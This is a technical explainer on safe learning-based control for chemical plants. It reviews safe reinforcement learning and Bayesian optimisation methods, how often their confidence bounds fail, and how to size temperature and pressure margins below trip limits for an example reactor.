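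- The optimiser is designed to keep every intermediate policy within the limit, but this requires unbiased estimates of cost and its gradients, which the researchers cannot guarantee.
- Learning begins with 200,000 steps in which violations do not count, because a network with random weights cannot predict danger.

The penalty λ would have to be very large to match the proof. For q state variables, costs of at most c per step and noise with standard deviation R, the proof's bound on the effect of model error corresponds to

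λ = Hc(1 + √q)β/R.

For a 24-step batch with three state variables, c = 1 and β = 3, the penalty is about 20 per step even where the disagreement is only a tenth of the noise. The true cost of a step is at most 1. Tuning λ by hand makes learning possible, but the guarantee no longer applies.

As and colleagues tested this version on Safety-Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, with a limit of 25 cost units per 1,000-step episode. ActSafe violated the limit much less than three competing methods but earned slightly less reward than one of them, LAMBDA. In harder versions with rare rewards, it exceeded the limit once in one of three tasks.

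The unsafe warm-up took 200,000 steps, or 4% of the 5 million training steps. For a reactor with 24 decisions per batch, that is more than 8,000 batches, so the warm-up would have to come from a simulator or existing records.

### Plants that cannot restart

ActSafe limits only an expected total and starts each episode afresh. A continuous reactor runs for months without a restart and must keep its temperature within limits throughout. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, address this case. Their controller repeatedly makes a plan that satisfies two conditions:

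- For every plausible model and every allowed disturbance, the plant stays within its limits and ends in a known safe set of states.
- For at least one plausible model, the plant passes through states where the uncertainty is large.

The controller learns something whether or not that favourable model is right. The plant either follows the predicted path and reaches the informative states, or departs from it and reveals an error in the model. The controller must always be able to return to the safe set, but it can replan before it does.

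Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the state stays within its limits at every time step and the controller becomes nearly optimal in finite time. The guarantee covers the actual temperature, not just its mean, because the proof assumes a known maximum size for the noise. It holds for Gaussian process models with a known B, and for other models only if a comparable error bound is available. Like SafeOpt, the controller cannot discover good policies that are separated from the known safe ones by unsafe ones. They demonstrated the method on car racing and drone navigation.

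### Constrained optimistic exploration without a dynamics model

Some neural controllers skip the dynamics model and use networks called critics to estimate each action's total future reward and cost directly. In off-policy learning, critics train on stored data from earlier policies, so they need fewer new trials. Off-policy learning also lets the controller explore with a different policy from the one it is improving, so exploration can be unsafe even if the final policy is safe.

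Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, present an algorithm called COX-Q that limits the cost of exploring. It starts from the current policy's action and moves it in the direction that most increases an optimistic reward estimate. Let m be the maximum step, r the remaining cost budget, and s the rate at which the estimated cost rises along that direction. The step length is then

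- m, if the cost falls (s < 0)
- the smaller of m and r/s, if the cost rises and some budget remains
- zero, if the cost rises and the estimate already exceeds the budget.

Suppose the limit is 12 hot hours, the current action is estimated to lead to 9, and each extra degree of jacket temperature adds 1.5. A planned increase of 4 °C then shrinks to (12 − 9)/1.5 = 2 °C. When the estimate is already over the limit, COX-Q also changes the direction of the step so that estimated reward does not fall and estimated cost does not rise. It reduces the maximum step further if the cost in recent trials has been too high.

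The step rule uses the average cost estimate rather than an upper bound, so it is not pessimistic in the way LC-LUCB and ActSafe are. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it does not control cost effectively while the critics are inaccurate, especially early in training. In their robot navigation tests, the critics' cost estimates were too low at first, and the robots exceeded the limit. They also warn that the critics' estimates may be too similar in unfamiliar situations, which would make the uncertainty estimate too small.

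The table shows the number of collisions and off-road events during 512,000 steps of simulated driving, excluding the first 5,120. ORAC explores optimistically without limiting the cost of exploration. The version here uses the same type of critic as COX-Q. CAL estimates costs cautiously and does not explore optimistically.

| Scenario | CAL | ORAC | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 1,544 | 3,215 | 1,665 |
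| Intersection | 739 | 3,589 | 1,123 |
| T-junction | 1,675 | 3,837 | 1,794 |

COX-Q had roughly a third to half as many unsafe events during training as ORAC, but more than CAL in every scenario. The extra exploration improved the final policy. In 2,000 test drives at the intersection, COX-Q had 12 collisions and CAL had 23. Each method had only one training run per scenario, so small differences mean little. Training that causes more than a thousand unsafe events could not be done on a reactor.

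### Learning against disturbances

A plant's behaviour also depends on conditions that the controller does not choose, such as the temperature of the cooling water. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) represents these conditions as an opponent that tries to reduce reward and break the constraint. Its algorithm, RHC-UCRL, builds on an unconstrained method from *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Both methods use the same extra control inputs as H-UCRL.

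The constraint makes this harder because the worst disturbance for reward may differ from the worst for safety. Cold cooling water could slow the reaction and reduce the yield, while warm water could raise the peak. The usual dual method combines reward and weighted cost into one score, so it can miss this difference. RHC-UCRL instead subtracts a large penalty when a policy breaks the limit and adds nothing for staying further below it.

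The RHC-UCRL controller is optimistic about both the reward and the constraint, despite the word "pessimistic" in the title. Only the opponent uses pessimistic estimates, so the method does not guarantee zero violation. Ganguly and colleagues prove that, for suitable models, regret and the sum of positive excesses over the constraint limit grow more slowly than the number of episodes. Their bounds contain the factor β^H, which is about 280 billion for β = 3 and a 24-step batch.

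The algorithm also chooses the opponent's actions during training. Engineers could do this in a simulator or on a test rig, but not if the opponent were the weather. In simulations of a pendulum and a pole on a cart, RHC-UCRL kept its cost below the threshold for almost all of training. The unconstrained method persistently exceeded it, starting at about episode 1,000 in the cart task.

### How logged data provide a safe start

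Most plants have operating records, and a controller can learn from them offline before it runs the plant. These records can supply the baseline policy and initial confidence set that a safe learner needs to start.

Behaviour cloning, the simplest baseline, copies what the operators did. In a network-control example in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this policy is safe but cannot improve on past practice, while other offline methods improve cautiously by staying close to the data. The baseline still needs checking, because offline data do not directly show how a new policy will perform.

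The first confidence set comes from a dynamics model trained on the same records. It is narrow near past operating conditions and wide elsewhere. In the running example, more records from 120 °C would hardly narrow the bounds on the peak at 140 °C.

Logged data can also mislead. The usual confidence bounds hold when operators choose settings based on earlier results, but can fail when they also use unrecorded information about the current batch. If operators lowered the jacket temperature whenever the feed smelled impure, and impure feed reacts more strongly, the records would make hot settings look safer than they are.

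Offline training does not remove the need for safe exploration. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a policy trained offline must meet online safety requirements as soon as it starts collecting new data.

### SOOPER: falling back on the offline policy

The SOOPER algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses an offline-trained policy as a fallback within each episode. This policy must be safe under every model in the first confidence set. If the policy comes from a simulator instead of recorded data, the set contains every model within a known distance of the simulator.

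Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and then following the baseline. It takes the action if the total is below the limit and otherwise follows the baseline. Suppose the limit is 12 hot hours and the batch has already had 5. If the proposed action followed by the baseline could add at most 6, the total is 11 and SOOPER takes the action. If the next proposal gives a total of 12.5, the baseline takes over. After every accepted action, the baseline can therefore finish the batch within the limit.

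SOOPER trains the new policy in the learned model, where an imagined episode ends as soon as the baseline would take over. The policy then receives the lowest reward that the baseline might earn from that point, so it learns to avoid handing over control when it can safely earn more on its own. A bonus proportional to the model's uncertainty encourages the policy both to seek reward and to expand the safe set, so SOOPER has no separate stage that ignores reward.

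Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode stays within the limit on expected cost. They also bound the regret during learning, which ActSafe's theorem does not. The regret bound grows as γ^(7/2)√K over K episodes, where γ again measures how much the trials can reveal. The bound therefore guarantees that average regret shrinks towards zero only if γ grows more slowly than about K^(1/7).

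The assumptions are similar to ActSafe's, but the baseline must also meet a demanding condition: from every state, its expected future cost must be no higher than that of the best constrained policy. A recipe that is safe from a normal start may not meet this condition halfway through an unusually hot batch. For a reactor, a suitable baseline might be cooling as hard as necessary from any state, even if that spoils the product.

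The offline test used a baseline trained on 2 million recorded transitions from a simulated robot navigation task. SOOPER then improved on the baseline and outperformed the competing methods while keeping the measured cost within the limit. A plant that logs one reading per second collects 2 million in 23 days, but readings from steady operation contain far less information than varied ones. SOOPER also stayed within the limits on five tasks whose dynamics differed from those used to train the baseline. These experiments used neural ensembles, for which the required error bound remains an assumption.

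*Failure-Aware RL* (2026) applies a similar idea to robot manipulation. It fine-tunes an offline-trained policy and switches to a separate recovery policy when the predicted risk of failure exceeds a threshold. The switch protects the robot only if the prediction is accurate.

### Proved guarantees and measured violations

The table separates what the theorems guarantee from what the researchers observed during learning.

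| Method | Proved guarantee | Measured during learning |
|---|---|---|
| ActSafe, Gaussian process | Expected cost within the limit in every episode | No safety cost in ten-episode simulations |
| ActSafe, neural networks | None | Fewer violations than competing methods, after an unsafe warm-up |
| SOOPER | Expected cost within the limit in every episode, if the model's error bound holds | Average cost within the limit in all simulated tasks, using neural networks |
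| COX-Q | None | 1,123 to 1,794 unsafe events per driving scenario |
| RHC-UCRL | Total violation grows more slowly than the number of episodes, for suitable models | Cost below the threshold for almost all of training |

The measurements for ActSafe's neural version and SOOPER are mostly averages, over 50 episodes for ActSafe and 128 for SOOPER. As with any limit on expected cost, the average can be good even when some episodes are dangerous. To judge whether such a controller suits a reactor, engineers would also need to know what share of episodes exceeded the limit and by how much the worst one exceeded it.

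## How often do the confidence bounds fail in practice?

In theory, a safe learner breaks its limit in at most a fraction δ of runs, but most published versions of SafeOpt and its relatives have replaced the rigorous width multiplier β with a constant. Fiedler and colleagues list β = 2 in the quadrotor experiments of Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, β = 3 in work by Baumann and colleagues (2021) and β = 4 in work by Sukhija and colleagues (2022). The rigorous formulas then available were hard to compute and often so cautious that the learner could not explore. In their 2026 review, Stenger and colleagues report that most practical applications still use a constant such as 2 or 3.

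### How often β = 2 fails

Fiedler and colleagues first tested the bounds without a controller. They generated 100 random functions on the interval from −2 to 2, each with an RKHS norm of 10. For each function they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy readings, fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel to each data set, and checked whether the whole function lay within two standard deviations of the estimate. On average, the bound failed somewhere on the interval for 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets per function. All the readings came from between 0 and 1, so many of these failures probably occurred where there was no data.

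The standard deviation of that count was 3,882, close to 4,453, the largest value possible with that average. So β = 2 must fail on nearly every data set for some functions and on almost none for many others, which makes a good record on one plant weak evidence that the bounds will hold on another.

A broken bound does no harm if the learner never relies on it, so the researchers also ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on each function, with a slope limit 10% above the steepest slope they measured. With β = 2, an average of 3.95% of runs included at least one unsafe trial. On the worst function, 28.62% did.

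They then replaced the fixed multiplier with the rigorous β and called the result Real-β-SafeOpt. It made no unsafe trials with δ = 0.01 and the true norm of 10. When they set the norm to 2.5, 1,338 of 10,000 runs on the worst function were unsafe, although δ = 0.01 allows only 100.

The table gives the results over all 100 functions. Final performance is how far the recommended setting is above the safety threshold, as a share of the largest possible distance. LoSBO is a variant that does not need the norm for safety.

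| Method | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Rigorous β, norm set to 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Rigorous β, true norm of 10 | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Rigorous β, norm set to 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 90.90% |

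The kernel can also be wrong. Its length scale sets the distance over which the modelled function typically changes. In another test, Fiedler and colleagues made the length scale four times too long, so the modelled function was much smoother than the real one. They report unsafe trials in 12.57% of all runs, but in only 943 of 10,000 (9.43%) for the worst function. These figures cannot both be right, since an average cannot exceed the worst case, but either is about ten times the permitted rate. Practitioners often re-estimate the length scale during a run, and the usual safety proofs do not cover this.

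Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, found the same weakness in simulations with a length scale three times too long. Even with noise-free readings, SafeOpt's cumulative share of unsafe trials was above 30% for a significant part of a 50-trial run.

Another simulation modeled a flow reactor at 140 to 200 °C, with a constraint on selectivity, which is roughly the share of converted material that becomes the desired product. The true norm was unknown, so it was set to 3. With that value, SafeOpt met its safety target only when the measurements were noisy enough, because the formula for β widens the bounds as noise increases.

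### Why a bound that is usually right can still be unsafe

If errors are normally distributed, an upper bound at two standard deviations is too low for only 2.3% of settings, but the controller tends to pick those settings because it searches for high yields.

Suppose a controller can choose from 100 untried recipes whose estimation errors are unrelated. Ten have a mean peak of 172 °C. The other 90 have a higher yield but a mean peak of 181 °C, just over the 180 °C limit. Each estimate has a standard deviation of 3 °C, so with β = 2 a recipe passes if its estimated peak is at most 174 °C.

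Each of the 90 hot recipes has about a 1% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 59%, and the controller then chooses one for its higher yield. It therefore runs an unsafe recipe more often than not, even though each bound is correct with 97.7% probability. With β = 4, the chance of an unsafe choice falls below one in a thousand, but on average only one of the ten safe recipes still passes.

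In a smooth process, neighbouring settings have similar errors, so a bound has fewer separate chances to fail. However, SafeOpt deliberately runs settings at the edge of its safe set to expand it. Fiedler and colleagues point out that the true values there are likely to be close to the limit, where even a small error can matter. Checking the bounds at randomly chosen settings would therefore underestimate the risk.

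### Does the record of successful experiments justify a fixed β?

Many experiments with a fixed β have gone well, and Fiedler and colleagues accept that it can be a useful rule of thumb. That record is consistent with their simulations, in which a run with β = 2 had, on average, a 96% chance of making no unsafe trial. At that rate, ten runs in a row would all be safe about two times in three, so a few successes are not enough to distinguish a 4% failure rate from a negligible one.

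Researchers can also adjust β after a few test runs, and a robot often survives a failed trial. They can't tune β this way on a plant with a hard limit, because the first unsafe trial may damage the plant. β = 2 can be a reasonable choice where occasional small violations are acceptable. In the simulations above, it began exploring in more runs than the rigorous bound with the true norm, and it found better settings.

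### When the bounds are too wide

Overstating the norm is safe but can prevent exploration. Real-β-SafeOpt never started exploring in 30% of runs that used the true norm and 68% of runs that used twice the true norm.

The reactor shows how this can happen. Suppose the controller has run so many batches at the baseline that it knows the peak there exactly, 165 °C. The Gaussian process has a prior standard deviation of 15 °C, and the kernel gives a correlation of 0.99 between the baseline and the next set-point. The standard deviation that remains at the next set-point is

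15 √(1 − 0.99²) = 2.1 °C.

With β = 2, the upper bound there is about 4 °C above the estimate, or roughly 169 °C, so the controller can move. With β = 10, it is 21 °C above, or about 186 °C, so the controller must stay where it is. The remaining uncertainty comes from the difference between the two settings, so more baseline batches cannot reduce it. A slope limit can help because it lets the controller infer the next peak directly from the well-measured baseline.

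Tokmak and colleagues show the effects of underestimating and overestimating the norm on a single function whose true norm is 5. SafeOpt made unsafe trials with an assumed norm of 1 and failed to find the optimum in the trials available with an assumed norm of 25.

Even the true norm can make the bounds too cautious, because it depends on how the function behaves across the whole range of settings. A reactor may respond gradually to changes within its normal range and sharply above it. The sharp response raises the norm, which widens the bounds everywhere, even though the controller should never use those higher settings.

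### LoSBO: safety from a slope limit and a noise limit

Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), by Fiedler and colleagues, takes the Gaussian process out of the safety test. It needs a slope limit L and a limit E on the noise in any single reading. After a reading y at setting x, it permits every setting x′ for which

y + E + L|x − x′| ≤ τ.

The proof is short. The noise is at most E, so the true cost g(x) is at most y + E. The slope limit then gives

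g(x′) ≤ g(x) + L|x − x′| ≤ y + E + L|x − x′| ≤ τ.

Suppose a batch with a set-point of 140 °C has a measured peak of 172 °C. If the noise is at most 3 °C, the true peak is at most 175 °C, which is 5 °C below the 180 °C limit. If the peak rises by at most 2 °C per degree of set-point, set-points up to 142.5 °C are allowed.

Under this guarantee, every trial is certain to be safe if both limits are correct and the first setting is safe. The Gaussian process only determines which permitted setting to run next, so a wrong kernel or β can waste trials but cannot make them unsafe. Engineers can therefore tune β freely during the run.

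Noise can push a reading above the limit even when the setting is safe, which might trigger an emergency stop. To avoid such false alarms, the researchers suggest setting E to twice the largest possible noise, as they did in their tests. Even with this choice of E, LoSBO had the best final performance in the table. The researchers have not proved that LoSBO always explores well, and they suspect that it could get stuck on some unusual functions.

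The simulations used correct slope and noise limits, so they do not show how LoSBO behaves when either is wrong. The noise limit needs particular care because LoSBO never removes a setting once it has permitted it. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 °C and an engineer sets E to 6 °C, a reading will be more than 6 °C too low in 2.3% of batches. Over 100 batches at one setting, the chance of at least one such reading is 90%, and a single one can cause LoSBO to permit an unsafe setting.

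Tokmak and colleagues object that the slope limit is also unknown and about as hard to estimate from data as the norm. But engineers can check a slope limit against a heat balance, which they cannot do with the norm.

### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak and colleagues still use the norm, but they estimate B instead of guessing it. Before each trial, their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the readings so far and computes the norm of each. It discards some of the largest norms and sets B to the largest one left. A neural network supplies a second estimate, which can raise B but not lower it.

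The experiments allowed a 10% probability that B is too small and a 1% probability that the random sample is misleading, which let the algorithm discard almost 80 of the 1,000 norms. With δ = 0.01, the theorem then guarantees a safe run with a probability of 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, subject to the 1% chance of a misleading sample. SafeOpt guarantees 99% at the same δ if B is known, so estimating B makes the formal guarantee much weaker.

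The theorem also assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random functions, which the researchers acknowledge amounts to a prior belief about the process. In a test on 200 functions, the algorithm underestimated the norm only twice. But they built those functions from random sums of kernels, much like the functions the algorithm generates, so the test is little evidence of how often the algorithm would underestimate the norm for a reactor with a sudden runaway.

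A local version estimates a separate norm for small regions around each past trial, so rough behaviour far away need not widen the bounds. In six simulated control tasks with up to eight inputs, it improved the reward every time and made no unsafe trials. SafeOpt often made unsafe trials when the assumed norm was small, and mostly explored too cautiously or stopped early when it was large.

Other recent methods also use sampling to build the bounds. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) covers different kinds of noise but still relies on the RKHS norm. The safety theorem in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) applies to each iteration separately, which is weaker than a guarantee for a whole run.

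The superconvergence method of Wenzel and colleagues extrapolates the norm from finer and finer grids and needs no random functions. For sufficiently smooth targets, the computed norm approaches the true one at a rate that depends on a power of the grid spacing. One algorithm fits a curve to the computed norms and extrapolates it to zero spacing. A second estimates how much the norm can still grow and adds that amount to the computed norm to get an upper limit.

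Both algorithms were accurate on test functions with known norms. For x² and the roughest of three kernels, they gave 1.59172 and 1.59188 for a true norm of 1.59164. The researchers write that the second algorithm always gave an upper limit, but their results include one tiny exception, where it gave 4.49873 for a true norm of 4.49880. They call the algorithms partly heuristic because the theory concerns ever finer grids and a real grid is finite.

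They also applied the first algorithm to an existing control law for a stirred-tank reactor and estimated the control law's norm as 46.0. They then approximated it from 50 points, and the resulting error bound held at every point they checked on a 100 by 100 grid. On a live plant, the method would need many safe, noise-free readings. The tests with one input used up to 513 points, which would take more than eight months at two batches a day.

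### Conformal calibration: controlling how often violations happen

Conformal calibration does not try to prove a bound correct in advance. It watches how often the bound fails and adjusts the width to match. Zhang and colleagues apply it to SafeOpt in an algorithm called SAFE-BOCP. The user chooses a permitted share α of unsafe trials, which must be greater than zero. The algorithm then keeps a running score v and updates it after each trial:

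vₖ₊₁ = vₖ + η(eₖ − a).

Here eₖ is 1 if trial k was unsafe and 0 otherwise, η controls the size of the adjustment, and a is a target slightly below α. The score sets β as follows:

- If v is 0 or less, β is zero, and the controller judges settings by the estimate alone.
- If v is between 0 and 1, β is the number of standard deviations that covers a fraction v of a normal distribution.
- If v is 1 or more, β is infinite, and the controller may run only the settings known to be safe at the start.

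The proof uses the last rule, which ensures that the next trial is safe once v reaches 1, so v can never exceed 1 + η(1 − a). Since v rises with the number of unsafe trials, this caps their total. The algorithm sets a so that the cap equals α times the planned number of trials. The proof assumes nothing about the kernel, the norm or the slope.

In a run of 100 batches with α = 10%, η = 2 and a starting score of zero, a is about 0.086. If the first batch overheats, v rises to 1.83 and the next five batches must use known safe settings. If all later batches are safe, β is 2.2 for the seventh batch and 1.3 for the eighth, and returns to zero by the thirteenth.

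A long safe period also builds up an allowance for later violations. If the first 50 batches are safe, v is −8.6, and four batches in a row could then overheat without raising β above zero. The guarantee still holds, since it only requires that at most 10 of the 100 batches overheat. A batch 1 °C over the limit also counts the same as one 50 °C over.

When readings are noisy, it is uncertain which trials were unsafe, so the algorithm counts a trial as unsafe unless its reading is inside the limit by a certain margin. For 25 trials, normally distributed noise and 90% confidence, that margin is about 2.6 standard deviations of the noise. In the flow-reactor simulation, this version met its safety target at every noise level tested. In a noise-free test with the correct kernel and a permitted violation rate of 10%, the algorithm's final settings reached 84.5% of the best possible value, compared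 with about 83% for SafeOpt.

*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen, 2026) extends the method to limits defined relative to a known baseline. In a reactor, for example, a new recipe might have to produce no more by-product than the old recipe would have produced from the same delivery of raw material. The operators never see the old recipe's result for that batch, so the method estimates a cautious bound on it from past records. That bound can also fail, so the method aims for a lower violation rate to compensate.

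In the main example, a trial of a blood-pressure drug allows 1% of treatments to violate the constraint, because nobody can guarantee that none will. At that rate, a reactor running two batches a day would exceed its limit about seven times a year.

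## How large a margin do temperature and pressure limits need?

Most of the bounds in earlier sections apply to the mean peak temperature, but a plant limit applies to every batch. The controller therefore has to keep its predicted peak below the limit by a margin that process engineers call the back-off. In the example reactor, the back-off starts at 8.6 °C and falls to 5.3 °C as the controller learns. The right size also depends on what happens when a batch exceeds the limit, which in turn depends on the plant's other safeguards.

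### The ladder of limits

A plant has several limits for the same temperature. Chemical Processing's *Process Safety Management Audits Find Confusion Common* distinguishes operating limits from safe limits. Operating limits enclose the normal range, and a process that leaves this range may suffer upsets or make poor product. Safe limits come from the equipment's design, and exceeding them can injure people or damage the plant. Between the two, operators and automatic systems still have some time to bring the process back to its normal range. Often there is no further buffer above the safe limit.

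The US rule in eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* requires companies that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals to record safe upper and lower limits for quantities such as temperature and pressure, the consequences of going outside them, and the design basis of the relief system. Their operating procedures must explain how to avoid or correct deviations from the operating limits.

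The example reactor might have the following ladder.

| Limit | Temperature | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| Operating target | 171 °C | The controller accepts no higher predicted peak |
| Operating limit | 180 °C | An alarm sounds and operators respond |
| Trip | 190 °C | An automatic system stops the heating and starts full cooling |
| Relief device | 200 °C | The vapour pressure opens a relief valve |
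| Design limit | 210 °C | The vessel may fail above this temperature |

The gaps have to allow for response times. In its advice on preventing overfilled fuel tanks, the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) recommends choosing alarm levels from the pumping rate and the response time, so that operators have time to act. For a reactor, the heating rate takes the place of the pumping rate. If the alarm is set 10 °C below the trip and operators need 12 minutes to respond, a reactor heating at 0.5 °C per minute warms by 6 °C in that time and stays below the trip. At 2 °C per minute, it reaches the trip after five minutes, before operators can respond.

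### Why the learner's limit belongs below the trip

A trip should rarely have to act. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, classes a protective system as "low demand" if it has to act no more than once a year. Suppose the trip fails once in every 100 demands. If the learner triggers it once every ten years, it will fail to stop the reactor once every 1,000 years on average, but if the learner triggers it ten times a year, it will fail once every ten years.

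A learner that uses the trip point as its limit will trigger the trip whenever its model is slightly too optimistic. In a three-tank test, *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) sets the water-level constraints at the low-low and high-high levels, 45% and 87%. On many plants these levels activate the trip, so a learner with these constraints would have no margin.

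The trip also has to be independent of the learner. The Process Safety Leadership Group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009) treats a control-system failure as an event that protection layers must respond to. A protection layer must be effective, auditable, and independent of both the original failure and the other layers. The learner's pessimistic test does not qualify, because the same model error can lead the learner to choose a dangerous setting and allow that setting to pass the test.

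Shared sensors cause a similar problem. If the controller and the trip share a thermometer that reads 12 °C too low, the trip set at 190 °C acts at a true temperature of 202 °C, after the relief valve has opened.

HSE considers a learning system in direct control of a process "novel" and asks for an adequate assessment of its risks. The assessment should confirm that the learner cannot change or bypass the trip, and should also consider how staff will react to frequent trips. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2019) describes a site where staff habitually disabled safeguards to keep production running, because the material tended to solidify when it stopped moving. After a partial power failure, the pressure rose to a dangerous level because staff had bypassed the pressure interlock and disabled too many relief valves.

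### Calculating the back-off

A back-off has to cover four sources of error:

- **Model uncertainty:** the true mean peak may be higher than the model predicts.
- **Batch-to-batch variation:** some batches run hotter than the mean.
- **Sensor bias:** the thermometer may consistently read too low.
- **Overshoot:** the temperature may keep rising after the controller starts cooling.

In the reactor, the model's standard deviation is 1.5 °C at first, and the controller uses a width multiplier of 3. Individual peaks vary around their mean with a standard deviation of 1 °C, so an allowance of 3.1 °C covers all but about one batch in 1,000. The thermometer may read up to 1 °C too low. Overshoot would need a separate allowance if the controller predicted only the temperature at each hour, but this model predicts the peak itself.

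| Allowance | At the start | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| Model uncertainty | 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 °C | 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 °C |
| Batch-to-batch variation | 3.1 °C | 3.1 °C |
| Sensor bias | 1.0 °C | 1.0 °C |
| Total back-off | 8.6 °C | 5.3 °C |
| Highest permitted prediction | 171.4 °C | 174.7 °C |

If the predictions in the running example match the true means, with linear interpolation between the listed set-points, the controller can use a set-point of about 126 °C at the start and 129 °C after learning, which raises the yield from about 75% to 77%. Even a perfect model would leave a back-off of 4.1 °C, which only a more consistent process or a better thermometer could reduce. The allowance for variation can easily be the largest part of the back-off. With the standard deviation of 3 °C used in earlier examples, it would be 9.3 °C, and the highest permitted prediction at the start would be 165.2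 °C, almost the same as the baseline's peak.

Adding the allowances keeps the share of batches that exceed the limit at 0.1%, even if the model is 4.5 °C too low and the thermometer 1 °C too low. Engineers often combine independent errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares instead. Here that would give a joint standard deviation of 1.8 °C and, with a multiplier of 3 and the same bias allowance, a back-off of only 6.4 °C. With the same model and thermometer errors, the resulting bound of 173.6 °C would put the true mean peak at 179.1 °C, and about 18% of batches would exceed the limit.

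### Why confidence per decision misleads

A controller that decides every five minutes makes 105,120 decisions a year, so a bound that is correct 99.9% of the time would be wrong for about 105 of them. The table assumes normally distributed errors and a controller that always operates exactly at its bound. It also covers a controller that decides once per batch, at two batches a day.

| Standard deviations | Chance of exceedance per decision | Per year, every five minutes | Per year, once per batch |
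|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 2,400 | 17 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 142 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 3 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.03 | 0.0002 |

A controller that often operates well below its bound will have fewer exceedances. But the most profitable setting tends to lie close to the limit, so a good optimiser will operate there much of the time. Real errors can also have heavier tails than a normal distribution, which matters most at four or five standard deviations.

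A larger multiplier can reduce risk only so far. According to HSE, nobody may claim fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 11 years, for an ordinary process control system. With a decision every five minutes, the calculated rate falls to that level at about 4.8 standard deviations. Beyond that point, stuck valves, broken sensors and software faults matter more than the width of the confidence bound, so any further reduction in risk has to come from independent protection.

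### Model errors persist

The counts above assume that each decision's error is independent. Batch-to-batch variation behaves roughly like that, but a model that predicts too low a peak at one setting will do so again at the next decision. If the error never changed, a multiplier of 3 would still give an average of 142 exceedances a year per plant, but about one plant in 740 would exceed the limit at every decision and the rest never would.

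New readings usually correct such an error if the controller updates its model. But a bias in the thermometer affects every reading, so more data reduce the controller's estimated uncertainty without making its model more accurate.

An optimiser also selects for settings where the model's predictions are too favourable. *Optimal Control of Dynamic Gas Networks Using Gaussian Processes with Chance-Constraint Reformulation* (Adebiyi, Ferrando and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a simulated gas network with eight nodes and three compressors. The controller had to keep the pressure above 3 MPa with as little compression work as possible. It used a chance constraint, which requires the model's estimated probability of a violation to stay below a chosen tolerance.

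A Gaussian process trained on 722 simulated operating points passed its accuracy and coverage checks on 4,490 others. But with a nominal tolerance of 1%, the controller broke the pressure limit in 71% of the schedules it chose.

Adebiyi and colleagues then checked the chosen settings with an exact physical solver and added the results to the model's data. In steady operation, this brought the risk within every tolerance they tested. They counted a tolerance as met only if the upper 95% confidence bound on the violation rate did not exceed it, so with a 1% tolerance, a controller could break the limit at most once in 500 accepted schedules. When conditions changed during the day, violations still exceeded the tolerance, so the researchers also adjusted the multiplier using observed errors.

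A live reactor has no exact solver, so engineers would have to make these checks in a simulator or through cautious trials. Either way, they should test the settings the controller would select.

### Equal temperature errors give unequal pressure errors

In a closed vessel containing water and its vapour, temperature determines the vapour pressure. Standard steam tables show that the relationship is strongly curved.

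| Temperature | Vapour pressure (absolute) | Difference from 180 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 160 °C | 6.2 bar | −3.8 bar |
| 170 °C | 7.9 bar | −2.1 bar |
| 180 °C | 10.0 bar | – |
| 190 °C | 12.6 bar | +2.5 bar |
| 200 °C | 15.5 bar | +5.5 bar |

An upward error of 10 °C therefore raises the pressure more than a downward error of 10 °C lowers it. The effect also depends on the starting temperature, since warming from 120 to 130 °C adds only 0.7 bar. A fixed pressure margin that is more than enough at 120 °C can be too small at 180 °C.

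If the controller predicts 180 °C, give or take 20 °C, the corresponding pressures run from 6.2 to 15.5 bar. A symmetric band of the same total width around 10.0 bar, the pressure at 180 °C, would end at 14.7 bar, which is 0.8 bar too low. The controller should calculate the upper temperature bound and convert it to pressure. Because pressure always rises with temperature, the pressure bound is as likely to be correct as the temperature bound. If the vessel also contains trapped air or the reaction releases gas, the controller must add their pressure.

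When the model learns pressure directly, a transformation can serve the same purpose. Adebiyi and colleagues reshape the distance to the pressure limit so that its errors are closer to a normal distribution. The transformation leaves zero unchanged and preserves the order of values, so a safe pressure remains safe after it. The test is then

μ ≥ zσ,

where μ and σ are the predicted mean and standard deviation of the transformed distance, and z is the multiplier for the chosen tolerance.

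### Drift and late measurements

An allowance for sensor bias is valid only until the thermometer drifts beyond it. If the reading can fall by 0.2 °C a month relative to the true temperature, an allowance of 1 °C lasts five months after calibration. HSE recommends calibrating with equipment traceable to national standards and comparing the protection system's readings with those of the control system. The comparison can reveal drift in one sensor, but it can miss drift if both sensors drift together. Changes in the reactor itself, such as deposits on the cooling surface, need a separate drift limit like the one in TVSafeOpt.

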